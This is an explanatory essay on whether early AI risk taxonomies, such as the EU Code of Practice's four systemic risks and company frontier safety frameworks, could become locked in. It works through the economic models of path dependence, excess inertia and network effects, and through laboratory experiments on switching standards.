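# Can early AI risk taxonomies lock in the wrong categories for decades?

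## What AI risk categories are and what locking them in would mean

A risk taxonomy is a list of categories for sorting dangers, with rules for what belongs in each. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) began publishing these lists in late 2023, and the European Commission published one in 2025. The lists are short, and a few headings recur. "CBRN" groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into one category. Cyberattacks usually have their own heading. "Loss of control" covers AI systems that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down.

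Companies organize work around these categories. For each danger on the list, they build tests, set a capability threshold (the level of ability at which stronger safeguards become due) and report the results. Other dangers get this work only if someone argues for it. A wrong list would misdirect effort, and would keep doing so for a long time if nobody could change it. Some writers on AI policy expect choices made now to last for decades.

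### What a place on the list brings with it

The European list shows most fully how risk categories are written and applied. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, and companies may use it voluntarily to help them comply with the EU's AI Act. The relevant chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers only the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall within its scope.

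The drafters named four risks. CBRN risk means that a model could enable attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for instance by lowering the barriers for malicious people. Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure. Loss of control is defined above, and the drafters say its possible causes include deception, self-replication and AI systems that improve other AI systems. Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

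A company that signs the Code must assess all four for every model the chapter covers. For each, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, runs up-to-date tests, estimates how probable and how severe the harm is, and continues monitoring after release. It must also define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, with at least one tier above the model's present level. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes one such threshold from Google, which a model reaches when it can help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cut their cost to a tenth or less.

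The safeguards depend on the tiers. If the company judges a risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections, and assess it again. Protections might include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or limiting access to vetted users. Before release, the company sends a report to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. The report includes test results, random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the company's reasons for thinking the risks acceptable.

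Accident reporting uses different categories. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental-rights law. Manipulation has no deadline of its own. So the four named risk categories affect testing and safeguards much more than accident reporting.

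Signatories must also draw up a wider list of possible risks beyond the four named ones, under five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The drafters' examples include privacy, the environment and concentration of power. A risk stays on the company's list if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact can spread at scale. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the same division between risks that companies must "always assess" and others that they are expected to find for themselves.

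Companies have to test for cyber offence by default, but they test for concentration of power only if someone successfully argues that they should. Even then the obligation is looser, because a company may do without tiers for an unnamed risk if tiers are unsuitable. How much this matters in practice depends on how seriously companies take the open search for other risks.

### Company lists, consensus lists, catalogues and legal lists

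A company's list of risk categories binds only that company, which can also rewrite it. The list is part of the company's frontier safety framework, a published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a limit. A Future of Life Institute comparison of policies in force in late 2025 shows how much these lists can differ. Anthropic named CBRN weapons and autonomous AI research as its most pressing risks and kept cyber operations under evaluation. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but put nuclear and radiological dangers in a lesser "research" class, splitting CBRN, which others treat as one category. Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation, while Anthropic had considered persuasive AI but left it out because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". The comparison found no published framework from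 the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

An industry consensus list records what several companies already agree on. The best example is *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its three domains are CBRN, advanced cyber threats and advanced autonomous behaviour, and each member's framework covers at least two of them. The Forum keeps the list short because it thinks special treatment suits risks that a new model makes worse than existing tools do, that could cause harm on a very large scale (tens of billions of dollars, say), that have a credible path to that harm, and that could strike suddenly or irreversibly.

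Researchers compile much longer catalogues, but listing a risk in one creates no duty. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes the largest catalogue it uses, the MIT AI Risk Repository, as a review of over 1,700 risks drawn from 74 frameworks. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) merged several taxonomies because the existing ones did not work together. Catalogues also group risks differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) groups them by impact, under headings such as information integrity and critical systems, and has no top-level heading for CBRN.

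A legal list gets its force from a statute. The European list counts as legal even though signing is voluntary, because it helps companies meet binding duties. Changing the list takes a public procedure, whereas a company can amend its own policy by an internal decision. If lock-in happens anywhere, it is most likely in law. An error in a research catalogue could remain for years and do little harm.

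### Four terms from economics

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on early events and not only on the merits of the options. Suppose the first few households on a street use a certain messaging app for neighbourhood news. The next family joins it because the neighbours are there, which makes the app more useful to whoever comes next. Economists say an option has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. If the first households had picked another app, the whole street might be using that one today.

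Now a better app appears. Moving to it means losing old messages, learning new menus and persuading forty households to move together. These burdens are the switching cost. If they keep the street on the old app, the street is locked in. Lock-in means that users stay with an option because leaving it is too burdensome, even if a better one exists.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, distinguishes path dependence from lock-in in the same way. Path dependence explains how history shapes a development, and lock-in explains why the result is hard to reverse. Following earlier work in political science, Jedlička attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routine and sometimes small accidents.

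Risk lists already show something like increasing returns. In August 2025 METR, a research organisation that works on frontier AI risk, released its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* into the public domain. Developers can copy this model policy, which mainly follows the European chapter. A new developer can adopt the European categories by filling in blanks, while one that prefers other categories must write a policy from scratch. This saves only a modest amount of work, since drafting a policy takes little effort compared with testing. The saving would grow if tests, audits and government forms all used the same categories.

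### Several claims inside one question

The idea that an early AI risk list could lock in the wrong categories involves at least four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

*The early list of categories persists.* Anyone can check this by comparing successive versions, provided they decide beforehand what counts as the same category, since a category can keep its name while its contents change. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each listed AI that builds better AI as a separate category, while the European drafters included it under loss of control.

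A category's survival does not by itself show that it persists because it came first. The Frontier Model Forum argues that governments everywhere generally acknowledge the risks in company frameworks, and that international law already bears on some of them. If so, a committee starting from scratch in 2035 would probably list CBRN again, and its presence on both the old and new lists would not be evidence of path dependence. Manipulation is a better test because well-informed drafters disagreed at the start about whether to include it. If it stays on the lists that had it and off those that did not, whatever researchers learn in the meantime, the initial choice is probably the reason.

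The original drafters chose the wrong categories only if a better list was available at the time. A better list would steer tests and safeguards towards the dangers that turn out to do the most damage, and for the gravest dangers nobody yet has enough evidence to judge that. Alternatives do exist. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, want companies to assess environmental harm before they release a model, including harm that spreads slowly as industries reorganise around AI. Such harm fits badly with the Forum's interest in sudden catastrophe, but a different or longer list is not automatically better.

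Keeping a worse list of risks is wasteful only if switching to a better one would have been worth the cost, a distinction drawn by economists who study standards. New categories require new tests and thresholds, and they break the comparison between old models and new ones. A difficulty peculiar to risk lists is that developers pay most of the cost of switching, while the public bears most of the harm from a danger nobody tested for. A change can therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the firms that would have to make it.

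The claims build on one another, so someone moderately confident in each should be less confident that all of them are true. As an illustration only, if the first claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true, and each later one has a 70 per cent chance given those before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent.

The question's fifth claim is that lock-in could last for decades. The Forum dates the first company frameworks to late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs, so the oldest of these lists is about three years old. The European one is less than a year and a half old. Evidence from AI can therefore show at most whether early signs point towards decades of lock-in, and the claim has to rest on theory and on older classifications.

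### Who expects early choices to last

Bommasani and colleagues make the fullest case that early choices can become locked in. In work that Governor Gavin Newsom of California requested in 2024, they concluded that early design and governance choices "can create enduring path dependencies". Their main example is the internet, whose engineers wrote the first protocols for a small, trusted community. Critics were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s, and in 1988 a graduate student's worm compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to the incident but did not change the network's underlying structure. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the flaws were locked in by the time the network became commercial.

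The example shows that early choices can persist, but it is weaker evidence that lists of risks will. Millions of machines had to use the same protocol, whereas no technical requirement keeps people using a risk taxonomy. The authors also conclude that people should act early, while the opportunity is open, which is a reason to adopt a list now. Their discussion of tobacco is more relevant, because weaker federal rules overrode stronger state ones, and an early rule can likewise override later, better ones. The authors see this danger in their own approach too, and advise governments to keep the ability to revise thresholds and replace the metrics behind them.

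Other writers assert that the effects will last decades more than they argue for it. Iluobe and Selvan write that the frameworks now being set up "will shape AI trajectories for decades" to explain why African governments should take part early. Their evidence, 35 official statements and a set of national strategies, concerns what those governments currently emphasise. Jedlička says more about the mechanism, counting the safety frameworks of leading AI companies among the "foundational imprints" that early decisions leave on later systems. But the same paper predicts that AI's development will branch and sometimes reverse, and that lasting differences between regulators make full global standardisation unlikely. If so, several risk lists might each become entrenched in a different territory, with no single list adopted everywhere.

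The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from over 100 independent experts, describes a dilemma for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

The people who write the lists mostly expect to revise them. The Frontier Model Forum says companies can add or amend risks in their frameworks as understanding improves, and notes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already reconsidered which risks to cover in their second versions. This is some evidence against lock-in, but the Forum speaks for the companies concerned, and the revisions came when lists were still easy to change.

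The chairs of the European chapter were less sure that revision would happen unprompted. On the day the Code came out, they asked the Commission to set up a regular review, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They gave an example of a rule that could soon become outdated. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models exceeded that threshold when the law passed, but estimates the chairs cite suggest that hundreds may do so within a few years. In the same statement, they called their chapter a possible "starting point for global standards". That aim conflicts with regular revision, because each additional country that copies the four categories is another party to persuade when they need to change.

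## How a small early lead can become permanent

Alfred Marshall speculated in 1890 that if several competing firms each gained by growing, the market would go to "whatever firm first gets a good start". Economists could add little to this because their theory could not predict which firm that would be. W. Brian Arthur, then at Stanford University, made progress by treating adoption as a series of choices that people make in an unpredictable order. Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, presents the model behind much later discussion of lock-in. Four leading journals rejected the paper over six years before the *Economic Journal* accepted it, according to the Santa Fe Institute's profile *W. Brian Arthur*. The version published in 1989 has more than 13,000 citations, according to Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*.

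Arthur had machines and engineering standards in mind. Whether the result holds for lists of AI dangers depends on the assumptions behind it.

### The lead at which taste stops mattering

Suppose many people use an outdated machine, and two replacements, A and B, come onto the market. Each person buys when their old machine wears out, picks whichever replacement is worth more to them at that moment, and keeps it. Half of the buyers are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. How much a replacement is worth to a buyer also depends on how many people have already chosen it.

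| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B |
| Type S | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B |

Here a_R is what A would be worth to a type R buyer if nobody else had it, n_A is the number of people who already have it, and r is the value each of them adds. Type R prefers A, so a_R is larger than b_R. For type S, b_S is larger than a_S. Returns are increasing when r and s are positive.

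Arthur imagines an observer who knows all these numbers but not when each machine will wear out, so to the observer the next buyer is as likely to be R as S. Chance enters the model only through this unknown timing, which Arthur calls "historical small events".

At first everyone follows their own taste. A type R buyer gives up A when B pays more:

b_R + r·n_B > a_R + r·n_A

Rearranging gives

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R) / r

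So type R chooses B over A once B's lead exceeds the strength of R's taste divided by the value of one extra user. Likewise, type S chooses A over B once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b_S − a_S) / s.

While the lead lies between these two limits, each R buyer adds one to A's lead and each S buyer takes one away, so the lead moves like a running count of heads minus tails. Once A's lead passes the limit for type S, both types buy A. Each purchase then increases the lead and makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so nobody has a reason to choose B. Mathematicians call such a limit an absorbing barrier.

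### A worked example

Suppose type R users get 10 from option A and 8 from option B (a_R = 10, b_R = 8), plus 0.5 for each earlier user of the option they choose (r = 0.5). Type S users get 8 from A and 10 from B, plus the same 0.5. Each type prefers its favorite by 2, so the two options tie for that type when the other option leads by four users. If ties go to the leader, the market locks at a lead of 4. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a mathematical appendix that treats adoption as a random walk, breaks ties at random, so the market locks at a lead of 5.

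The market is certain to lock eventually, because seven buyers of the same type in a row would carry the lead from any open position to a limit, and a long enough series of coin tosses will contain such a run. The two sides are symmetric, so A and B each win half the time.

The market locks after 16 buyers on average. If the lead is now d, the next buyer makes it d + 1 or d − 1 with equal probability, so the squared lead becomes d² + 2d + 1 or d² − 2d + 1, which average d² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by 1 per buyer on average, and it takes an average of 16 buyers to go from 0 to 4². If A wins after exactly 16 buyers, it has ten users and B has six. But one in eight runs locks after only four buyers, just over half lock by the twelfth, and about one in twenty is still open after forty.

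Until the market locks, the lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one, so its average final value equals its starting value. Suppose A starts 2 ahead and the market locks when either side leads by 4. If A wins with probability p, the average final lead is 4p − 4(1 − p), and setting this equal to 2 gives p = 0.75. Two early adopters, who may have chosen A for reasons unrelated to its merits, have raised its chance of winning from 50 to 75 per cent.

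After the market locks, every buyer chooses A, so 36 buyers later its lead has grown to 40. To a newcomer with no preference of its own between A and B, A's extra users are worth 40 × 0.5 = 20. The newcomer will choose B only if B would be worth over 20 more than A without any other users. If A would be worth 10 without them, B would have to be worth more than 30. Each further buyer who chooses A raises that threshold by 0.5.

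Lock-in takes much longer when each adopter adds less. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a version with the same tastes, 10 against 8, in which each earlier adoption adds only 0.1. Lock-in then requires a lead of more than 20 adopters, which takes about 400 adopters on average because the wait grows with the square of the required lead. Even weak increasing returns lead to lock-in if enough people adopt, but the outcome stays open for a long time first.

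The two types need not be equally common. If 60 per cent of buyers are type R, A wins about 84 per cent of the time from a level start. At 80 per cent, it wins more than 99 per cent of the time. An option that most adopters favour for its own sake will therefore usually win, so its success is poor evidence of a lucky start. CBRN is a likely example, because a committee starting from scratch would probably list it again.

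### Constant and diminishing returns

If r and s are zero, earlier adoptions don't make an option more valuable, so each type of buyer always chooses the option it prefers, however large the other option's lead. The lead still varies at random, and after 10,000 buyers it is typically about 100, which gives the two options 50.5 and 49.5 per cent of the market. As more people buy, the shares approach half each.

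With diminishing returns, each adopter makes an option less attractive to the next. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. If r and s are −0.5 in the worked example, type R abandons A when A gets more than 4 ahead, and both types then choose B until the lead shrinks. The limits are the same as before, but a lead that passes one now shrinks instead of growing, so the options share the market.

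Arthur sums up the differences between these cases with four properties. The table gives the result for each.

| | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flexible | No | Yes | No |
| Ergodic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Path-efficient | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |

An outcome is predictable if the observer can forecast the final market shares with an error that shrinks to zero as the number of buyers grows. With constant or diminishing returns, the correct forecast is that each option gets half the market. With increasing returns, the observer knows that one option will take the whole market and can calculate each option's odds, but cannot know which will win.

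A market is flexible if a small change in payoffs at any stage can still alter some later choices. In the worked example, a subsidy of 0.5 for everyone who buys B changes the lead needed to lock the market to 5 for A and 3 for B. Starting the subsidy when the market opens raises B's chance of winning from 50 to 62.5 per cent, but starting it when A leads by 40 changes nobody's choice. Small subsidies also fail under constant returns because they are too weak to outweigh a buyer's taste.

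Arthur therefore stresses timing. A government that clearly prefers one option does best to support it at the start. Later, a small subsidy for the losing option achieves nothing, while a large one may drive out the leader and create a new lock-in.

In an ergodic process, different orders of arrival lead to the same market shares in the end. In the worked example, though, the same four R buyers and four S buyers can produce different shares depending on the order in which they arrive. If the R buyers come first, A is 4 ahead when the first S buyer arrives, and all eight buy A. If the S buyers come first, all eight buy B. If the types alternate, each option gets four buyers.

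In the 1983 paper, Arthur calls a process path-efficient if, at every stage, the choices people have made serve them at least as well as the ones they passed over would have. Increasing returns do not guarantee this. The worked example is not the clearest illustration of this, because a win for A suits half the buyers and disappoints the other half.

### How everyone can end up with the worse option

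Arthur's 1989 article includes a starker case, which Puffert reproduces. All buyers are alike. Option A gives the first buyer a payoff of 10, and each adoption adds 0.1. Option B gives the first buyer only 4, but each adoption adds 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after, because A keeps improving while B stays at 4. B would have caught up after 30 adoptions, and after 90 its payoff would have been 31, compared with 19 for A. Chance plays no part in this result. Buyers get locked into A because each considers only the next payoff.

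Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, argue that this result needs very restrictive conditions. If buyers knew how the payoffs would develop, and everyone benefited from later adopters, they would expect one another to choose B and choose it themselves. Even if buyers lacked this knowledge, an owner of B could offer early customers a discount and recover the money later, when B had become more valuable. Similarly, a landowner might attract the first firms to a district with cheap leases because later firms will pay more to be near them. An owner of B could afford to spend more on such offers than an owner of A, since B eventually creates more value.

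Their objection is strong where information is good and somebody can own the better option. But Puffert replies that people usually lack foresight about new, unproven products, so both suppliers and buyers may back A in the mistaken belief that it will stay ahead. Risk lists look more like Puffert's case than the landowner's, because nobody can yet tell which list is best, and nobody owns a risk category or could charge later users for it. The result is also less blameworthy if nobody could have known that B would turn out better, since the early adopters were then unlucky and no available arrangement would have corrected them.

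### What has to be costly for a risk list to lock in

Arthur left open whether these properties apply to the actual economy. His model fits risk lists less well, because several of its assumptions plainly fail for them.

Arthur's buyers choose once, whereas companies rewrite their safety policies, and several have already done so. This does not rule out lock-in. Suppose a company can change lists whenever it likes, and gains 0.5 for every other company now using the same one. Once A's lead reaches the limit, even the companies that chose B would move to A, so the market would become uniform sooner. What matters is what a company would lose by leaving. Roughly, a company on list A will move to list B only if B is better by more than

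r·d + c

where d is A's lead, r is the value of each fellow user, and c is the company's own cost of changing. Either part can hold a list in place. If both are close to zero, companies will follow the merits of the lists and Arthur's result does not carry over.

The company's own cost, c, is small if changing lists means editing a document, and larger if it means replacing tests and thresholds. Puffert, drawing on the economist Paul David, gives a reason why such costs persist even though every test eventually goes out of date. A railway's wheels and track wear out at different times, so new wheels have to fit the old track. A safety team that replaces its tests one by one is in a similar position if each new test has to fit the existing thresholds and reports. This could tie a company to its categories even if no other company used them.

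The value of fellow users, r, is harder to judge. Shared tests, audits and government forms would raise it, but the gains probably level off, since the twentieth company to use a cyber test adds less value than the second did. Arthur notes that two options can share a market when returns level off. If only the first three users of each option added value in the worked example, A's advantage from its users could never exceed 1.5, which is less than the taste gap of 2, so each type would keep choosing its favourite.

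More than one option can also survive when users have very different needs. In cotton spinning, ring frames were more efficient but could use only a narrow range of cotton grades, while the older mules could handle more. Because manufacturers had access to different cotton, both machines stayed in use until the 1920s. Similarly, companies or countries that face different dangers might keep different lists of AI risks.

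Lock-in also depends on the number of adopters. Arthur assumes an endless supply of buyers and notes that with a limited number lock-in is no longer certain. The European drafters expected their chapter to cover at most 15 companies. With 15 buyers, the worked example locks in about 60 per cent of the time. Puffert's version, with gains of 0.1, cannot lock in at all, because 15 companies cannot build a lead of 20. Lock-in among AI companies alone therefore requires each adopter to add a good deal of value. It becomes more plausible if auditors, insurers and government agencies also organise their work around the list.

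Arthur's basic model also leaves out translation between A and B, but somebody could publish a crosswalk for risk lists, a table that translates one list's categories into another's. Suppose a crosswalk gave each company half as much benefit from a user of the other list as from a user of its own. An extra user of A would then add only 0.25 to A's advantage over B, the limit would double to 8, and the average wait would rise from 16 adoptions to 64. With a perfect crosswalk, the lead would not matter, and returns would in effect be constant.

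Crosswalks work best when two lists divide the same dangers differently. For example, results from separate tests for biological and nuclear weapons can go into a single CBRN category. But a crosswalk cannot fill a gap in a list, because a company that has never tested for a danger such as manipulation has no results to translate.

In the model, choosing A means doing without B, but a company can add manipulation to its list while keeping CBRN and the other shared categories, so the categories compete only for staff, money and attention. However, the first company to test seriously for a neglected danger has to develop tests that later ones can reuse. It is like the buyer who would get 4 from B when A would give 10. No owner can expect to profit from covering that early loss, so a government or charity would probably have to. Arthur suggests that public authorities could pay to explore promising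 but unpopular options, but warns that exploring many unknown paths is expensive and that their eventual value is hard to judge.

Expectations about future adoption can strengthen or weaken all these effects. The basic model counts only past adopters, but Arthur thinks that users of a standard also care who will join later. If companies believe that one list will prevail, they have a reason to adopt it now, and their adoption can make the belief true even if they had little evidence for it. The chairs of the European chapter encouraged such a belief when they offered the chapter as a basis for global standards.

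The model has no regulator either, and a regulator could skip the random stage. If ten companies accept the same list on the same day, the lead in the worked example jumps past 4 at once. But a regulator can also move everyone to a different list together. Arthur describes an island where drivers have settled on one side of the road. Small inducements to individual drivers would not get them to change sides, but an order for everyone to change on the same morning might. So where a law has settled which list companies use, how long that list lasts depends largely on how easily lawmakers can change it.

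## Why groups stay with a standard they would rather leave

The drivers on Arthur's island might all prefer the other side of the road and still stay on their current side, because nobody wants to switch alone. In the mid-1980s the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner worked out when a group can change standards without an order from above. They used the term excess inertia for a group's failure to move to a new standard even though its members would be better off if all moved. Arthur's buyers look at what earlier buyers chose, but Farrell and Saloner's users try to guess what the others will do next, so a group can be stuck even if every member knows which standard is better.

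### An example with two users

Suppose two users share an old standard and a better one appears. Each must decide whether to switch without knowing the other's choice. The table shows one user's payoffs.

| | The other switches | The other stays |
|---|---|---|
| This user switches | 10 | 2 |
| This user stays | 5 | 6 |

Two users each get a payoff of 10 if both switch standards and 6 if both stay. But a user who expects the other to stay does better by staying (6 against 2), and one who expects the other to switch does better by switching (10 against 5). Either both staying or both switching can therefore last.

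Let p be the probability, in this user's judgement, that the other will switch. Switching is worthwhile if

10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 5p + 6(1 − p)

which simplifies to 9p ≥ 4. The user switches only if it thinks the chance is at least 4/9, or about 44 per cent. The 4 is what it loses by switching alone when both could have stayed (6 − 2), and the 9 is that loss plus the 5 it gains by joining a switch when it would otherwise be left behind (10 − 5). If switching alone paid 0, the loss would be 6 and the threshold 6/11, or about 55 per cent. That difference matters to a user who has no idea what the other will do and treats the odds as even. Such a user would switch at a threshold of 44 per cent and stay at 55, although the new standard is equally good in both cases.

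A crosswalk between the two standards raises the payoff from switching alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 4, the threshold falls to 2/7, or about 29 per cent. However, a crosswalk may also help whoever stays behind, which gives them less reason to follow. If it also raises the payoff from staying alone from 5 to 7, the threshold is 2/5, or 40 per cent, only slightly lower than without a crosswalk.

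Larger groups find it harder to switch. Suppose there are ten users, and a switch succeeds only if all ten make it. If anyone holds out, those who switched get 2 and those who stayed get 6, or 5 if only one stayed. For switching to be worthwhile, a user must still think success at least 4/9 likely, but that now depends on nine other people. If they decide independently and are equally likely to switch, each must be at least about 91 per cent likely to do so.

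### Why uncertainty matters more than compatibility

Now suppose one of the two users moves first, publicly and permanently. The other compares 10 with 5 and follows. The first user can predict this, so it compares 10 with 6 and switches. Farrell and Saloner showed in 1985 that the same reasoning works for any number of users if all of them prefer the new standard and know that the others do. The last user will switch once everyone else has. The user before it knows this and switches too, and so on back to the first. The need for compatibility is therefore not enough on its own to cause excess inertia.

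The problem returns when users do not know what the others want. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) assigns numbers to the 1985 model. Two players each have a private score between 0 and 10 for how much they like a new platform, and every score is equally likely. If both stay on the old platform, each gets 7, while a player left there alone gets 5. A player who switches alone gets their score, and if both switch, each gets their score plus 2. Each player can switch immediately, which is irreversible, or wait to see what the other does.

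A player with a score above 5 would like both to switch. A player with a score above 3 will follow a leader, because its score plus 2 is more than the 5 it would get by not following. But only a player with a score of at least 6 should lead. A player with a score of 5.8, for example, should wait. If it leads, the other follows with probability 0.7, so leading is worth 0.7 × 7.8 + 0.3 × 5.8 = 7.20 on average. If it waits, the other leads with probability 0.4, so waiting is worth 0.4 × 7.8 + 0.6 × 7 = 7.32. If both players have a score of 5.8, both wait and get 7, when they could have had 7.8 by switching.

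This exact failure is rare, since both scores fall between 5 and 6 in only 1 per cent of pairs. But if switching alone gives half the score, the threshold for leading rises from 6 to about 7.3, and the share of pairs in which neither starts, though both would like to move, rises to about 5 per cent. The risk of ending up alone contributes more to excess inertia than any attachment to the old platform.

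The same game can produce a switch that leaves the players worse off in total. Suppose one player has a score of 6.2 and the other 3.2, and each would get 7.0 if both stayed. The keener player switches first and gets 8.2, a gain of 1.2. The other follows because being left behind would be worse, and gets 5.2, a loss of 1.8.

### New users and stranded ones

Farrell and Saloner's *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) deals with a slower kind of change, in which the old standard already has users and new users arrive over time. The first people to choose the new standard have few others to share it with for a while, so they bear most of the burden of the transition. Suppose the first newcomer would lose 3 by choosing the new standard but would make it worth 1 more to each of the next ten. The group would gain 7, but the newcomer has no reason to accept the loss. If every early arrival thinks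 this way, the old standard survives.

The opposite failure is excess momentum, a rush to a new standard that harms the users of the old one more than it benefits those who move. Suppose a newcomer gains 4 by choosing the new standard, and each of ten existing users loses 1 because the newcomer does not join them. The group loses 6 overall, but the newcomer considers only the gain of 4. As more newcomers do the same, the existing users are stranded. For risk lists, these would be companies whose tests, thresholds and past results fit categories that nobody else still recognises. Resistance to a new list is therefore not always inertia in the economists' sense, because the resisters may face real losses that the reformers have ignored.

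In the 1986 model, the size of the gains and losses determines whether people adopt the new standard, keep the old one, or could do either depending on what they expect. A seller can influence the result by announcing a product early, which persuades some people to wait. The new standard then has more users at launch, and the old one has fewer in the meantime. This can cause a switch that would not otherwise have happened, including a harmful one. A temporary price cut by the owner of the old standard can prevent a switch and shut out a rival for good. A regulator that announced a new risk list two years ahead might likewise cause companies to delay building tests for the current one.

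Katz and Shapiro (1986), in *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities*, examined who pays to establish a standard. They define a technology's sponsor as an owner with reason to promote it, even at an early loss. If neither of two competing technologies has a sponsor, the one that is better now will probably dominate. If only one has a sponsor, it may win even if it is worse. If both do, the one that will be better later has the advantage, because its sponsor can accept losses now in expectation of future profits.

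In the two-user example, a sponsor could promise slightly more than 4 to anyone left alone on the new standard. Switching would then be the better choice whatever the other user did, so both would switch and the sponsor would owe nothing. The promise costs nothing because the sponsor knows that both users like the new standard. But Heggedal, Helland and Joslin calculated that in their game with private scores, each unit of money spent on such guarantees raised the players' payoffs by less than one unit.

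For risk lists, the closest thing to a sponsor is a public authority that wants companies to use its list. Katz and Shapiro's results suggest a drawback with or without a sponsor. If no list has one, categories that already have good tests probably have the advantage. If only one list has an official sponsor, that list could win even if it is worse.

### Do groups in a laboratory get stuck?

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce lock-in experimentally in 2009. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 participants played in groups of four for 15 periods. Only one platform, usually the worse of two, was open for the first five periods. Then the other opened, and players could choose between them in every period. Each group converged on a single platform, and never on the worse one. When the better platform arrived late and cost more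 to join, it took four periods to reach 90 per cent of the market. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes the experimenters' count of sixty such contests, none of which ended on the inferior platform.

Their results were close to what the theory predicts, though they concluded that the danger existed mainly in the minds of theorists. Their players knew the payoffs, so everyone could see which platform was better, and anyone who left could return a period later. The experiment shows that a head start alone does not trap a small group under these conditions, where Farrell and Saloner would expect the least inertia.

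Later work by the same researchers had similar results. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found that when one platform was simply better than the other, markets settled on the more efficient one even where the two could in theory have coexisted. Players, in groups of four or eight, converged on one platform even when the two were identical, according to Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)*.

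An independent team, Heggedal and Helland (2014), found that this success could easily fail. In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, they put 108 students in Norway into groups of four and forbade them to communicate. Each group had two players of each of two types, like two buyers and two sellers. In one version, a player earned 9 after fees if all four met on the better platform, 7 if all four met on the worse one, and 1 if alone. With Hossain and Morgan's original payoffs, the students repeated the earlier result.

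Heggedal and Helland then raised a single payoff. A player on the worse platform with both members of the other type and no competitor of its own type now earned 19 after fees instead of 8. No group could settle in that position, because the absent competitor would do better by joining, so standard theory predicts no effect. Yet when the worse platform had the head start, the better one's share in the last set of periods fell from 93 per cent with the original payoffs to less than 25 per cent with the new one. Heggedal and Helland explain this by simple learning, in which players repeat whatever has paid them well.

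These groups failed to agree on a platform, but they were not locked in. With the higher payoff, players changed platform from one period to the next 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent with the original payoffs, and they almost never settled together on the worse platform. History still had an effect. Heggedal and Helland found that a head start for the worse platform made players 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one with the higher payoff and 9 points less likely with the original payoffs, although the second figure is less certain.

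The game with private scores tests the theory under conditions closer to those it assumes. Heggedal, Helland and Joslin had students play 1,913 games in pairs, never with the same partner twice. Students whose scores made it best to copy their partner did so about nine times in ten, whether the partner had switched or stayed. Students found it harder to lead by switching first. Among those with scores above 7, 92 per cent led when switching alone earned them their full score, but only 71 per cent did when it earned them half. The theory predicts that nearly all should lead in both versions. Pairs most often failed because someone who should have gone first chose to wait.

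### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

If a group lacks leadership, a few people who will not give up might supply it. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* with 194 people recruited online, in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired members at random, showed both the same picture of a face and asked each to type a name for it. Players gained 10 cents for a match and lost 10 cents for a mismatch, according to the paper's *Supplementary Materials*. Every group soon agreed on a name. Then the researchers' confederates, whom the others could not identify, began entering a different name and kept to it for the rest of the experiment.

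In the five groups where confederates made up less than a quarter of the members, an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name by the end. In the other five, where confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, 72 to 100 per cent of the members ended up using it. In one pair of trials a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success. Simulations based on how many past rounds the players seemed to remember put the tipping point at about 24 per cent.

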